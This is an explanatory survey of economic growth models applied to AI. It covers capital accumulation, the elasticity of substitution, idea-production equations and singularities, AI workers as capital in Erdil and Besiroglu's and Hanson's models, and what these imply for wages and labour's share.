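# Economic growth models with AI capital and automated research

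## The Solow-Swan model and the production of ideas

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output, machines, workers and technology are linked and change over time. Economists built the standard models to explain steady growth, such as the rise of around 2% a year in US income per person over 150 years that Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). More recently, they have used the same models to ask what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) replaced people in producing goods and services or in research. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) surveys the possible outcomes. Growth could slow, rise permanently to a faster rate as it did with the Industrial Revolution, or keep accelerating. Output could even become infinite by a finite date. Trammell and Korinek regard that last outcome as physically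 impossible, but use it as a benchmark that an economy might resemble for a while before land, energy or something else runs short.

The predictions of growth models with AI depend heavily on their assumptions about how well machines can replace people and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Both assumptions come from older models that did not include AI.

### Saving, machines and the limit on capital

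Robert Solow and Trevor Swan each published a version of the basic model in 1956. Output, Y, depends on capital and labour:

Y = F(K, AL)

K is the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and anything else that people make and then use in production. L is the number of workers. A is the level of technology. In this form A multiplies labour, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling L. Economists call such technology labour-augmenting.

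F has constant returns to scale in capital and labor. Doubling both doubles output, because a firm can build a second identical factory and staff it with identical people. The second factory can use the same blueprints as the first because designs are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of a design leaves no less of it for anyone else. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) builds the economics of technology on this property. If A doubles along with K and L, output more than doubles. F also has diminishing returns to each input on its own. A worker's second computer adds less output than the first, and the tenth adds very little.

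Capital grows by a simple rule:

dK/dt = sY − δK

The left side is the change in capital per year. People save and invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the existing capital wears out.

The most common form of F is the Cobb-Douglas function Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α), in which α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third. Suppose α is 1/3, AL is fixed at 1, and each year the economy saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation. An economy that starts with K = 1 produces 1, invests 0.20 and loses 0.05, so its capital grows by 15% in the first year. By the time K has reached 8, output has only doubled, to 2. Investment and depreciation are then both 0.40, and growth stops. An economy that began with 27 units of capital would shrink, since it would invest 0.60 in the first year and lose 1.35. A higher saving rate only raises the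 level at which growth stops. At 40%, capital settles near 22.6 and output near 2.8, about 41% higher than before. Depreciation rises in proportion to the capital stock, while output, and therefore investment, rises more slowly, so depreciation eventually catches up with investment.

Lasting growth in this model therefore has to come from somewhere other than saving. Let the population grow by 1% a year and A by 2%, so that AL grows by 3%. The economy now heads for a steady state in which capital and output also grow by 3%. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. Setting that equal to 3% gives sY/K = 8%, and with s at 20%,

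K/Y = 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 2.5

The capital stock equals 2.5 years of output. People invest 20% of output, of which 12.5 percentage points replace worn-out capital, 2.5 equip the additional workers and 5 keep pace with technology. If the ratio of capital to annual output starts below 2.5, capital grows faster than 3% and the ratio rises; if it starts above 2.5, capital grows more slowly than 3% and the ratio falls. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio in a year-by-year version of the model, for the case where no saving goes to research.

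Output per person grows by 2% a year on this path, the same rate as A. A country that raised its saving rate from 20% to 30% would end up with a capital-output ratio of 3.75 and incomes about 22% higher than otherwise. It would grow faster on the way there, perhaps for decades, and then return to 2%.

Many papers put A in front of the whole function instead, as Y = A K^α L^(1−α). A is then total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of capital and labour. The two conventions give different growth rates of A for the same economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that in the TFP form, income per person grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. With α at one third, TFP growth of 1.33% a year yields income growth of 2%. Income grows faster than TFP because better technology raises output, people save part of the gain, and the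 extra machines raise output again. The multiplier, 1/(1−α), is 1.5 when α is a third and 10 when α is 0.9, which is one reason a technology that raised capital's share of production could matter so much.

### How easily machines replace people

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, σ, equals 1. This elasticity measures how readily one input replaces the other. If the price of machines relative to labour falls by 1%, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ%. At σ = 0 the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one alone are worthless. When σ is infinite, firms buy whichever input is cheaper.

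The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function lets σ take any value and keeps it the same however much of each input there is:

Y = [a K^ρ + (1−a)(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula has a zero in the exponent at σ = 1, where its limit is the Cobb-Douglas function. The table shows output as capital increases, with the workforce and technology fixed (AL = 1) and equal weights.

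| Capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 | 5,000.5 |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. In the first column, adding machines can never more than double output, because there are not enough people to work with them. At exactly 1, output has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in capital raises it only about threefold, and depreciation eventually stops capital from accumulating.

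When σ is above 1, neither input is essential. Output per machine falls as machines accumulate, but never below a floor, which is 0.25 in this example with σ = 2. Capital alone can then sustain growth if the saving rate is high enough. At a 20% saving rate, investment at the floor is 0.05 per machine per year, which only just covers depreciation of 5%, so the growth rate falls towards zero. At a 30% saving rate, it is 0.075, and growth tends towards a permanent 2.5% a year, even without new ideas or additional workers.

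σ also determines how income is divided between the owners of the inputs. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes abundant loses value so fast that its owners' share of income shrinks, and when σ is above 1, their share grows. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with consumer goods. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, and people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade ones, and spending shifted towards factory goods as their output grew. When σ equals 1, the shares stay constant whatever happens to technology. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, point out that this made the Cobb-Douglas version too rigid to explain the fall in labour's share of income across rich countries since the 1980s, and that economists could get around this with the CES function.

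In the later edition of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today to be no higher than 1. If it is below 1, adding machines cannot sustain growth, because output approaches a ceiling set by labour. Technology that only improves machines meets the same ceiling, since doubling the efficiency of every machine is equivalent to doubling their number. Only labour-augmenting technology raises the ceiling, which is why the Solow-Swan model multiplies labour, L, by technology, A. AI calls this choice into question, because a machine that does a person's work no longer complements labour as earlier machines did.

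### Where technology comes from

In the Solow-Swan model A rises at a rate that the modeller picks. The model thus traces growth in income per person back to technology and leaves technology unexplained. The usual remedy is an equation from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, which treats new ideas as something that researchers produce:

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^φ

R is research effort, for example the number of researchers adjusted for skill, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the discoveries made in a year if λ = 1, but less than doubles them if λ is below 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

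The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, each researcher adds more to A as A rises. If it is negative, each adds less, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. When φ is between 0 and 1, the percentage growth rate of A still falls as A rises, unless the number of researchers grows. At φ = 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in A doubles what each researcher adds per year, but that is only half the percentage growth because the stock is four times as large. With a constant number of researchers, percentage growth stays constant only if φ equals 1.

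Earlier research-based models set φ at 1. In those models, doubling research effort would permanently raise the growth rate, and steadily rising effort would make growth accelerate. Jones objected in 1995 that the records of the industrial countries show no such pattern. The 2022 review updates the comparison for the United States, where productivity growth has been flat or falling while the number of researchers has grown considerably. This evidence implies that φ is below 1.

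Steady growth follows in three lines. Divide the idea equation by A to get the growth rate of technology:

g_A = θ R^λ A^(φ−1)

For g_A to stay constant, the growth of R^λ must exactly offset the drag from A. That requires λ g_R = (1−φ) g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranged,

g_A = r g_R, with r = λ/(1−φ)

The ratio r, the return to research, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a lasting 1% rise in research effort. The economy moves towards this path when φ is below 1. If A grows faster than r g_R, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort expands, so the growth of A slows. If A grows more slowly than r g_R, its growth picks up.

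Trammell and Korinek draw a value of r = 1/3 from research on US productivity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of research effort between 1930 and 2015 at 4.3% a year, which it rounds to 4%. With r = 1/3, that 4% growth sustains growth in A of about 1.3% a year. If A is TFP and capital's share is a third, income per person grows by 2% a year. This fits the American record, but it is hardly an independent test, because economists estimated r from much the same record.

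With a return of one third, research effort has to rise eightfold to double A. If λ = 1 and effort stopped growing, technology growth would halve within 25 years, to about 0.7%, and keep falling.

A one-off increase in research effort also raises growth only temporarily. Suppose research effort doubled overnight and then resumed its 4% growth. With λ = 1, the growth rate of A would jump from 1.3% to 2.7%. Jones's formula for the speed of adjustment implies that half of this increase would be gone after ten years. Growth would eventually return to 1.3%, with the level of technology 26% above its old path. In the model, a sudden large supply of machine researchers would also raise growth only temporarily if the number of researchers then grew no faster than before.

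In these models, which economists call semi-endogenous, research drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort can keep growing. In the original models, that depends on population growth. But population growth contributed only around 20% of American growth since 1950, according to the growth accounting in the 2022 review. The rest came from more schooling, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can increase without limit. Jones concludes that growth could slow markedly, and counts automated research among the forces that could prevent it.

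Notation varies from paper to paper. Jones alternates between φ and β, where β = 1−φ, so φ = −2 and β = 3 describe the same economy, and the return to research, r, equals λ/β. The 2023 survey and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* both use β. Le Van and colleagues write the exponent on A as γ with a subscript and use φ for a mixture of several parameters. In the 2022 review, σ measures how strongly ideas raise output and is unrelated to substitution. The easiest symbol to confuse is r, because Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, not for the return to research. If AI supplies all research labour in proportion to A, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the return to research is 2, while Ord's exponent is λ + φ, or 1.5. The two quantities cross 1 at the same point, which makes them even easier to confuse.

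### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

Capital accumulation and the idea equation share a mathematical form. In each, a quantity grows at a speed that depends on how large it already is. Call the quantity x, let it start at 1, and write

dx/dt = g x^(1+ε)

The growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, is then g x^ε, which starts at g. If ε is negative, the rate falls as x rises. If ε is zero, the rate stays at g and x grows exponentially. If ε is positive, the rate rises with x and growth is super-exponential.

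Capital accumulation in the Cobb-Douglas case, ignoring depreciation, has ε = α−1, or −2/3 with the usual capital share, so growth slows, which restates the earlier result about capital. The idea equation with constant research effort has ε = φ−1, which is negative whenever φ is below 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) classify models of AI progress by the same test. They add up every way that better technology speeds further improvement, and ask whether a 1% rise in the level of technology raises the yearly addition to it by more than 1%. If it does, progress accelerates even with no growth in outside inputs, but if the increase is less than 1%, progress fizzles out. A new feedback loop matters because it can change the sign of ε.

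For any ε other than zero the equation has an exact solution:

x(t) = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

With positive ε, the expression in brackets reaches zero after 1/(εg) years and x goes to infinity. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, the only sense intended here. Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, derive the date for any starting value, and their formula reduces to 1/(εg) when x starts at 1. With an initial growth rate of 3% and ε = 0.5, the singularity occurs after about 67 years. The next table compares this case with the other two regimes, all starting from 3% growth. Each cell shows the size of x and then its growth rate.

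| Year | ε = −0.5 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 (2.3%) | 1.8 (3%) | 2.0 (4.3%) |
| 40 | 2.6 (1.9%) | 3.3 (3%) | 6.3 (7.5%) |
| 60 | 3.6 (1.6%) | 6.0 (3%) | 100 (30%) |
| 65 | 3.9 (1.5%) | 7.0 (3%) | 1,600 (120%) |

For the first 20 years, an observer with ordinary, noisy data would struggle to tell the columns apart, because most of the divergence comes at the end. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to ε. With the same initial growth, the singularity is 333 years away if ε = 0.1 and 33 years away if ε = 1.

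It may seem odd that anything can become infinite in a finite time. The paper *Financial bubbles* (2014) has a helpful example. A population grows by 2% a year, and each time it doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second half as long, the third half as long again. Infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years, because the sum of the shrinking intervals is finite. (If the growth rate rose smoothly with the population instead of in jumps, the date would come after 50 years.)

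Such a date is not a reliable forecast. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that world population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, a pattern compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. But population growth had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years before that date. They attributed this departure from the pattern to friction and the limits of a finite world. Ord points out more generally that a model of this kind can fit well over a large range of x and still fail before its singularity, much as an exponential fits the early part of an S-shaped curve.

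Ord also argues that the power-law form exaggerates how easily a singularity arises. With x^(1+ε), all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, but if dx/dt = x log x, the growth rate rises forever while x remains finite at every date. The length of the feedback loop matters even more in Ord's analysis. Suppose each generation of AI systems helps to build the next, and building one always takes at least some minimum time. Only finitely many generations then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur however large the improvements, though growth could still be super-exponential. This is a strong objection to taking infinity literally, but it is much less reassuring about the years before, since progress can become extremely fast without a singularity.

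From here on, explosive growth means world output growing by more than 30% a year, whether or not growth is accelerating. Some authors use the word for acceleration instead. Trammell and Korinek's "growth explosions", for example, are cases in which the growth rate rises without bound (Type I) or output becomes infinite in finite time (Type II). An economy that grew by 35% every year would double in little more than two years without accelerating, while one whose growth rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% over several centuries would be accelerating but still growing slowly. The idea equation can produce fast growth without acceleration. With r still at one third, if research effort grew by 40% a year instead of 4%, A would grow by about 13% a year instead of 1.3%, and would continue at that rate for as long as effort kept growing by 40% a year.

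## AI as capital that does the work of people

In the Solow-Swan model, saving alone cannot sustain growth, because each additional machine has fewer people to work with. AI could remove that limit if investment could buy machines that also do people's work. The simplest way to study this is to hold technology fixed and change only what capital can do. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) argued that whether computing could sharply accelerate growth depends mainly on how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs. His tests at the time suggested that no such acceleration was near. Easy substitution is not enough, because the machines must also produce a lot for what they cost.

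### Raising the elasticity of substitution above 1

Dividing output by capital in the CES function, where ρ = (σ−1)/σ, gives

Y/K = [a + (1−a)(AL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive. As capital accumulates while AL stays fixed, (AL/K)^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y/K → a^(1/ρ) = a^(σ/(σ−1))

Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, so it can grow forever only if

s a^(σ/(σ−1)) > δ

The original Solow model already allowed for endless growth through saving alone. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked through the case of σ = 2 with a workforce growing at rate n and capital that never wears out. Output per worker rises without limit if sa² exceeds n and levels off otherwise. de La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, derives the general threshold for σ above which income per person grows permanently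 faster than technology. Above that threshold, a higher saving rate permanently raises the growth rate.

Whether a real economy could cross the threshold depends on the weight a. Current data pin it down, because capital's share of income equals a(K/Y)^ρ. Rearranged, with the share and Y/K at their current values,

a^(1/ρ) = (capital's share)^(1/ρ) × Y/K

If the capital-output ratio is 2.5, the capital share is 0.35 and σ is 2 (so 1/ρ is also 2), output per unit of capital falls from 0.4 towards 0.35² × 0.4 = 0.049 as capital accumulates. With 20% saving, annual investment tends towards about 1% of the capital stock, far below depreciation of 5%. Capital therefore stops growing, even though σ is well above 1. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ.

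| σ | Long-run output per unit of capital | Investment per unit of capital at 20% saving | Saving rate that would just cover 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.017 | 0.3% | 292% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 1.0% | 102% |
| 5 | 0.108 | 2.2% | 46% |
| infinite | 0.14 | 2.8% | 36% |

At a 20% saving rate, even perfect substitution between machines and workers would not raise long-run growth. With capital's share of income at 0.35 and the capital stock at 2.5 times annual output, a unit of capital earns 14% of its value a year before depreciation. Perfect substitution stops that return from falling as capital accumulates, but does not raise it. An economy already on its steady path would stay there if σ, the elasticity of substitution, rose, because the current mix of machines and workers would still produce the same output.

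For output to grow by 30% a year with 20% saving and 5% depreciation, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 of output a year without human help. That is 12.5 times the 14 cents in the last row. A model of AI-driven growth therefore needs a price for the machine that replaces a worker, as well as an assumption that such a machine exists.

### An economy that can buy workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, build a model around that price. Output depends on workers and ordinary capital:

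Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

Here A is total factor productivity, which stays constant. L includes both people and AI workers, which are computer systems that each do as much work as one person. People and AI workers are perfect substitutes, but both still need buildings and equipment, K. The exponent 0.7 is labour's share of income.

Both inputs now grow through investment:

dL/dt = s f Y / c − δ_L L

dK/dt = s (1−f) Y − δ_K K

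Society saves a share s of output and spends a fraction f of those savings on AI workers, at a cost of c dollars each. The rest goes to ordinary capital. A fraction δ of each stock wears out each year. Because the human population is fixed, AI workers eventually make up almost all of L.

In the long run, the two stocks grow at the same rate. With equal depreciation, the ratio of workers to ordinary capital settles at f/((1−f)c). Substituting this into the second equation gives the growth rate:

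g = s A f^0.7 (1−f)^0.3 c^(−0.7) − δ

Growth is fastest when f = 0.7, so that AI workers receive the same share of investment as labour's share of income. Erdil and Besiroglu then choose A to match the United States in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. The formula becomes

g ≈ 1,262 s c^(−0.7) − δ

If depreciation is small enough to ignore, growth reaches 30% a year when

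c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7) dollars per worker

At a saving rate of 20%, the right-hand side is about $15,000, which is also their estimate of an AI worker's cost. The example is therefore almost exactly at the threshold for explosive growth. Each dollar of capital in this economy, counting AI workers as capital, produces about $1.51 of output a year, compared with 29 cents in the US data used for the calibration. Investing a fifth of that $1.51 makes the economy grow 30% a year.

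The saving rate is probably the least doubtful number here. Western countries have often saved 20% of output, and some East Asian ones much more. Higher returns could raise or lower saving, since people might invest more or might consume more because they expected to be rich. Trammell and Korinek use the standard condition for a household that chooses its own saving. Its consumption grows at the return on investment minus its rate of impatience, all divided by η, which measures its dislike of uneven consumption over time. With a return of 151%, impatience of 2% and η = 2, consumption would grow by about 75% a year and households would save about half of output. Saving would fall to 20% only if η were about 5.

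The estimate of c is much less certain. It starts from researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the cost of that much computing on Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that AI software will use it as efficiently as the brain does. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 would raise c tenfold and reduce growth to about 6%, before depreciation. Better software could cut c tenfold, and developers can run as many copies of their best system as their chips allow.

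The $15,000 cost of an AI worker does not include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot for work such as spot welding costs around $100,000, though mass production might lower the price substantially. In their formula, adding one such robot to every AI worker would cut growth from 30% to about 7%. Cheap computing alone would not be enough for 30% growth if most of the remaining human work were physical.

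They also consider whether an economy could absorb so much additional output. If the population doubled, production could double by supplying the same goods to more customers. AI workers who do not consume would have to supply many times more to the same people, which could be difficult without new or better products. They accept that this would make explosive growth harder if AI could not also speed up research. But they point out that bringing everyone up to the living standards of the richest residents of their own country would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. This answer is reasonable for the first few doublings of output but less convincing for later ones.

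### Recomputing the growth rate with current hardware

The example uses hardware prices from 2023. According to the research group Epoch AI (2026), the performance of AI chips per dollar has since grown by 49% a year, or about 3.3-fold over three years. If the cost of an AI worker fell in proportion, it would now be about $4,500, and the formula would give growth of about 70% a year instead of 30%.

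That calculation is too generous because $15,000 is a yearly cost, while c in the accumulation equation is the price of adding a worker that lasts until the chip wears out. The $15,000 is based on an H100 that costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years and runs at 40% of its top speed of 4 × 10^15 calculations a second. One chip then does the work of 1.6 brains, so an AI worker needs 0.625 of a chip, which costs $37,500 over the three years, or $12,500 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu round the inputs and get $15,000.

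A three-year life also means that about a third of the AI workforce disappears every year, which is too much to ignore. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that depreciation of around 30% would double the saving rate needed for explosive growth, to 40%. When the two kinds of capital wear out at different speeds, the growth rate solves

(g + δ_L)^0.7 (g + δ_K)^0.3 = 1,262 s c^(−0.7)

The table uses a saving rate of 20%, with depreciation of one third for AI workers and 5% for ordinary capital in the corrected rows.

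| Assumptions | Cost per AI worker | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 prices, original formula without depreciation | $15,000 | 30% |
| 2023 prices, full cost and depreciation | $37,500 | none |
| 2026 prices, original formula without depreciation | $4,500 | 70% |
| 2026 prices, full cost and depreciation | $11,300 | 15% |

The corrected model cannot sustain growth at 2023 prices, because replacing worn-out chips takes up too much investment. By 2026, its economy grows by about 15% a year, which is several times faster than any rich economy but half the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Epoch AI's range for the chip trend, 36% to 66% a year, gives growth of 9% to 23%. Reaching 30% would require a saving rate of 29% or a cost of about $6,700 per worker. Chips would reach that cost in a little over a year if they kept improving at the recent pace.

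These figures assume that energy costs fall as fast as the price of computing, although the original allowance for energy was large, as much as for the chip itself. Epoch AI notes that the chip prices also include a high profit margin for Nvidia, so the resources used to make an AI worker may cost less than the table assumes.

Rental prices suggest much less progress. Customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, 0.625 of a chip costs $15,000 a year, the same as the 2023 estimate. Rent is a poor measure of what it costs to produce computing power, because the H100 is no longer a new chip and its rent includes the owner's profit as well as power and buildings. But rent is what a firm would compare with a wage. The stable rent also illustrates a weakness that Erdil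 and Besiroglu concede. They take the price of computing as given, while a rush to hire AI workers would probably drive it up.

### Why growth is fast but does not accelerate

AI workers and ordinary capital together have constant returns to scale, so doubling both doubles output. Investment also doubles, and both stocks keep growing at the same percentage rate. In the equation dx/dt = g x^(1+ε), this means ε is zero. If output grew 30% a year, it would rise from $20 trillion to about $276 trillion within a decade, but the growth rate would still be 30%.

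Growth accelerates only if something else improves as well. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with machines that make more machines. If each machine can build one copy of itself a year, the stock doubles every year. If better technology then lets each machine build two copies, the stock triples in the next year. If the machines improve steadily, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and output grows double-exponentially but does not become infinite at a finite date. A continuing fall in c, the cost of an AI worker, has the same effect in the model of Erdil and Besiroglu. If c fell at the recent pace of chip progress, the growth rate in their original formula would rise by about a third every year, from 30% to 40% to 52%. Automated research would accelerate growth further, since the additional output could fund improvements in technology.

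Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, obtains fast, steady growth in a different way. His production function is

Y = A L^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02

In the model, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, including education, and L is the sum of human and machine workers. Technology A improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years (a continuous decline of 34.7% a year). The recent chip trend is slightly faster, with a halving time of about 21 months.

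At first, machine workers are too expensive, so firms hire only people. A computer is worth buying only if it earns the interest rate plus the rate at which its price is falling, because an investor who waits can buy the same machine for less. As computer prices fall, the wage eventually exceeds the cost of a machine worker. Firms then buy machine workers, whose number can grow as fast as demand requires. The exponent of 0.25 on labour now applies to an input whose price falls as fast as that of computers, so the growth rate changes as follows.

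Before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The numerators add up the forces that drive growth, and the denominators account for the reinvestment that magnifies them. After the change, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Unlike growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth in this model depends on falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling after the transition, the second line would become 1%/0.23, and growth would return to 4.3%. The models differ because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, and growth from accumulation at constant prices eventually fades. He chose diminishing returns to keep growth from accelerating and to make his estimates conservative. The result is very sensitive to this choice. If all three exponents are 20% higher,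 for a total of 0.92, the doubling time falls below six months.

Hanson also tries a version with learning by doing, in which technology improves with production experience. Reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, with computers taking over the difference, shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the economy accelerates continually. But this version assumes that experience lowers computer prices extremely quickly, which places the economy close to the threshold from the beginning. The result therefore shows how sharp the threshold is, but it is little evidence of how close any real economy is to it. Hanson supported his results with his own extrapolation of historical growth, whose median forecast was that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025. That date has passed without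 such a change.

### Wages and the labour share

In the 2026 edition of their survey, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, even without automated research. Their simplest case has perfect substitutes:

Y = bK + AL

Here b is what a unit of capital produces by itself in a year. Capital grows exponentially, while AL is constant or grows slowly, so labour's share, AL/(bK + AL), falls towards zero. This requires that saving is not negligible and b is not very low. The condition matters because, given the 14% return in the earlier calculation, an economy saving 20% would not meet it with today's machines.

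Wages can rise even as labour's share of income approaches zero. In the CES function with constant technology, the wage is proportional to output per person raised to the power 1/σ. The table shows what happens if capital accumulation alone multiplies output by 100, starting from a labour share of 65%.

| σ | Wage, as a multiple of today's | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 65% |
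| 2 | 10 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.6% |
| infinite | 1 | 0.65% |

Unless people and machines are perfect substitutes, abundant capital makes human work more valuable, but this effect shrinks as the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) rises. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots with immigration. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investment has equipped the additional workers. If their skills differ, the total wages of the existing population rise, although people in the most exposed occupations may lose.

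Wages can nevertheless fall when AI workers become cheap, because investors then stop buying the equipment that makes human workers productive. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the fall is large. US workers start with an average of $389,000 of capital each and earn about $78,000 a year. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, ordinary capital per worker, human or AI, falls in the long run to about $6,400, and the annual wage falls to about $23,000. The corrected calculation with 2026 hardware gives a wage of about $27,000. When output reached ten times its original level, human workers would receive about 2% of it.

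Wages after that depend on whether AI workers become cheaper faster than the rest of technology improves. In Trammell and Korinek's version, wages fall if total factor productivity (TFP) grows more slowly than capital's exponent times the rate at which robots become more productive for their cost. With an exponent of 0.3 and AI costs falling at the recent pace of chip progress, TFP would have to grow by about 12% a year to keep wages constant. Hanson's model has the same mechanism. Once machine workers are profitable, competition ties wages to the cost of running one, so wages halve every two years along with the price of computers and could eventually fall below what a person needs to survive.

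The outcome is much milder if AI workers are expensive when they first become available. If each cost $1 million, firms in the same calibrated economy would not buy any at first, because ordinary equipment would be a better investment. As people accumulated capital and wages rose, AI workers would become profitable. Further accumulation would then stop raising wages, but wages would not fall. At today's ratio of capital to workers, and ignoring the faster wear of computers, firms would buy AI workers immediately if the price were below about $900,000. Trammell and Korinek conclude more generally that if anyone can build machines that do all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if the machines never become cheaper.

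Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, is more optimistic about wages. The model treats AI capital as a separate input that replaces people in some tasks but complements labour overall. Better AI raises wages as long as the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and AI stays below a threshold, which Yango finds is well above the usual estimates. A simpler case shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose ordinary capital is fixed and earns a third of income, while a bundle of human and AI work earns the rest. Additional AI work lowers wages by leaving less capital for each unit of work, but it also raises them by complementing human work. The second effect is larger if σ between human and AI work is below 3. However, the usual estimates come from technologies that took over parts of jobs, so they are weak evidence about AI workers that can do whole jobs,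 for which σ could be much higher.

Some human work may also stay valuable because customers want it only from a person. In Hanson's model, if such work keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise in line with output per person instead of collapsing. A small protected sector therefore affects wages much more than growth. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI as possible examples. They also note that total spending on horses has not approached zero since cars replaced them, although economic theory cannot predict what the remaining human services will be worth. Tasks that machines cannot yet do could support wages in a similar way during partial automation.

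Labour's share could even stay constant during rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines alone can build more machines, but making consumer goods requires both machines and people, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function. If capital's exponent in that function is a third and the machine stock grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year and workers continue to receive two thirds of the income from making consumer goods. This result requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in that sector to be exactly 1.

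People as a whole do not necessarily become poorer when wages fall. In Hanson's model, human consumption can rise rapidly if people keep a constant fraction of all capital, including the machine workers or the debts those workers repay. The gains go to whoever owns the capital. People who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital income, as Trammell and Korinek note, so those with the most to lose from cheaper AI workers are also likely to own the fewest of them.

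## Automating production task by task

The AI workers in the previous section could do everything a person does, but most machines take over only some tasks. A combine harvester threshes grain, but people still decide what to plant and bargain with buyers. Economists represent this with task models, in which output requires many tasks and firms assign each one to capital or labour, whichever does it more cheaply. The effect of AI depends on how many tasks it takes over, how fast it improves at them, and how much output depends on the tasks that remain.

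### Old tasks and new ones

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but require more capital. In the simplest version of the model, output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of n tasks whose exponents add up to 1:

Y = A X₁^α₁ X₂^α₂ … Xₙ^αₙ

One worker can produce one unit of a task, and so can one unit of capital once the task is automated. The expression then reduces to Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. Capital's exponent, which is fixed in the Solow-Swan model, therefore rises as engineers automate more tasks.

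Firms automate a task only if the machine is cheaper. Suppose a machine rents for $20 an hour and processes 10 forms, while a clerk earns $30 and processes 20. The clerk costs $1.50 per form and the machine $2, so the clerk keeps the job until the machine can process more than 13 forms an hour. Automation takes longer where wages are low. Zeira found that such inventions spread only in countries with high productivity, which widens the income gap between countries.

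When a task switches from a clerk to a machine, the two cost the same at that moment. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, conclude that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the clerk would have.

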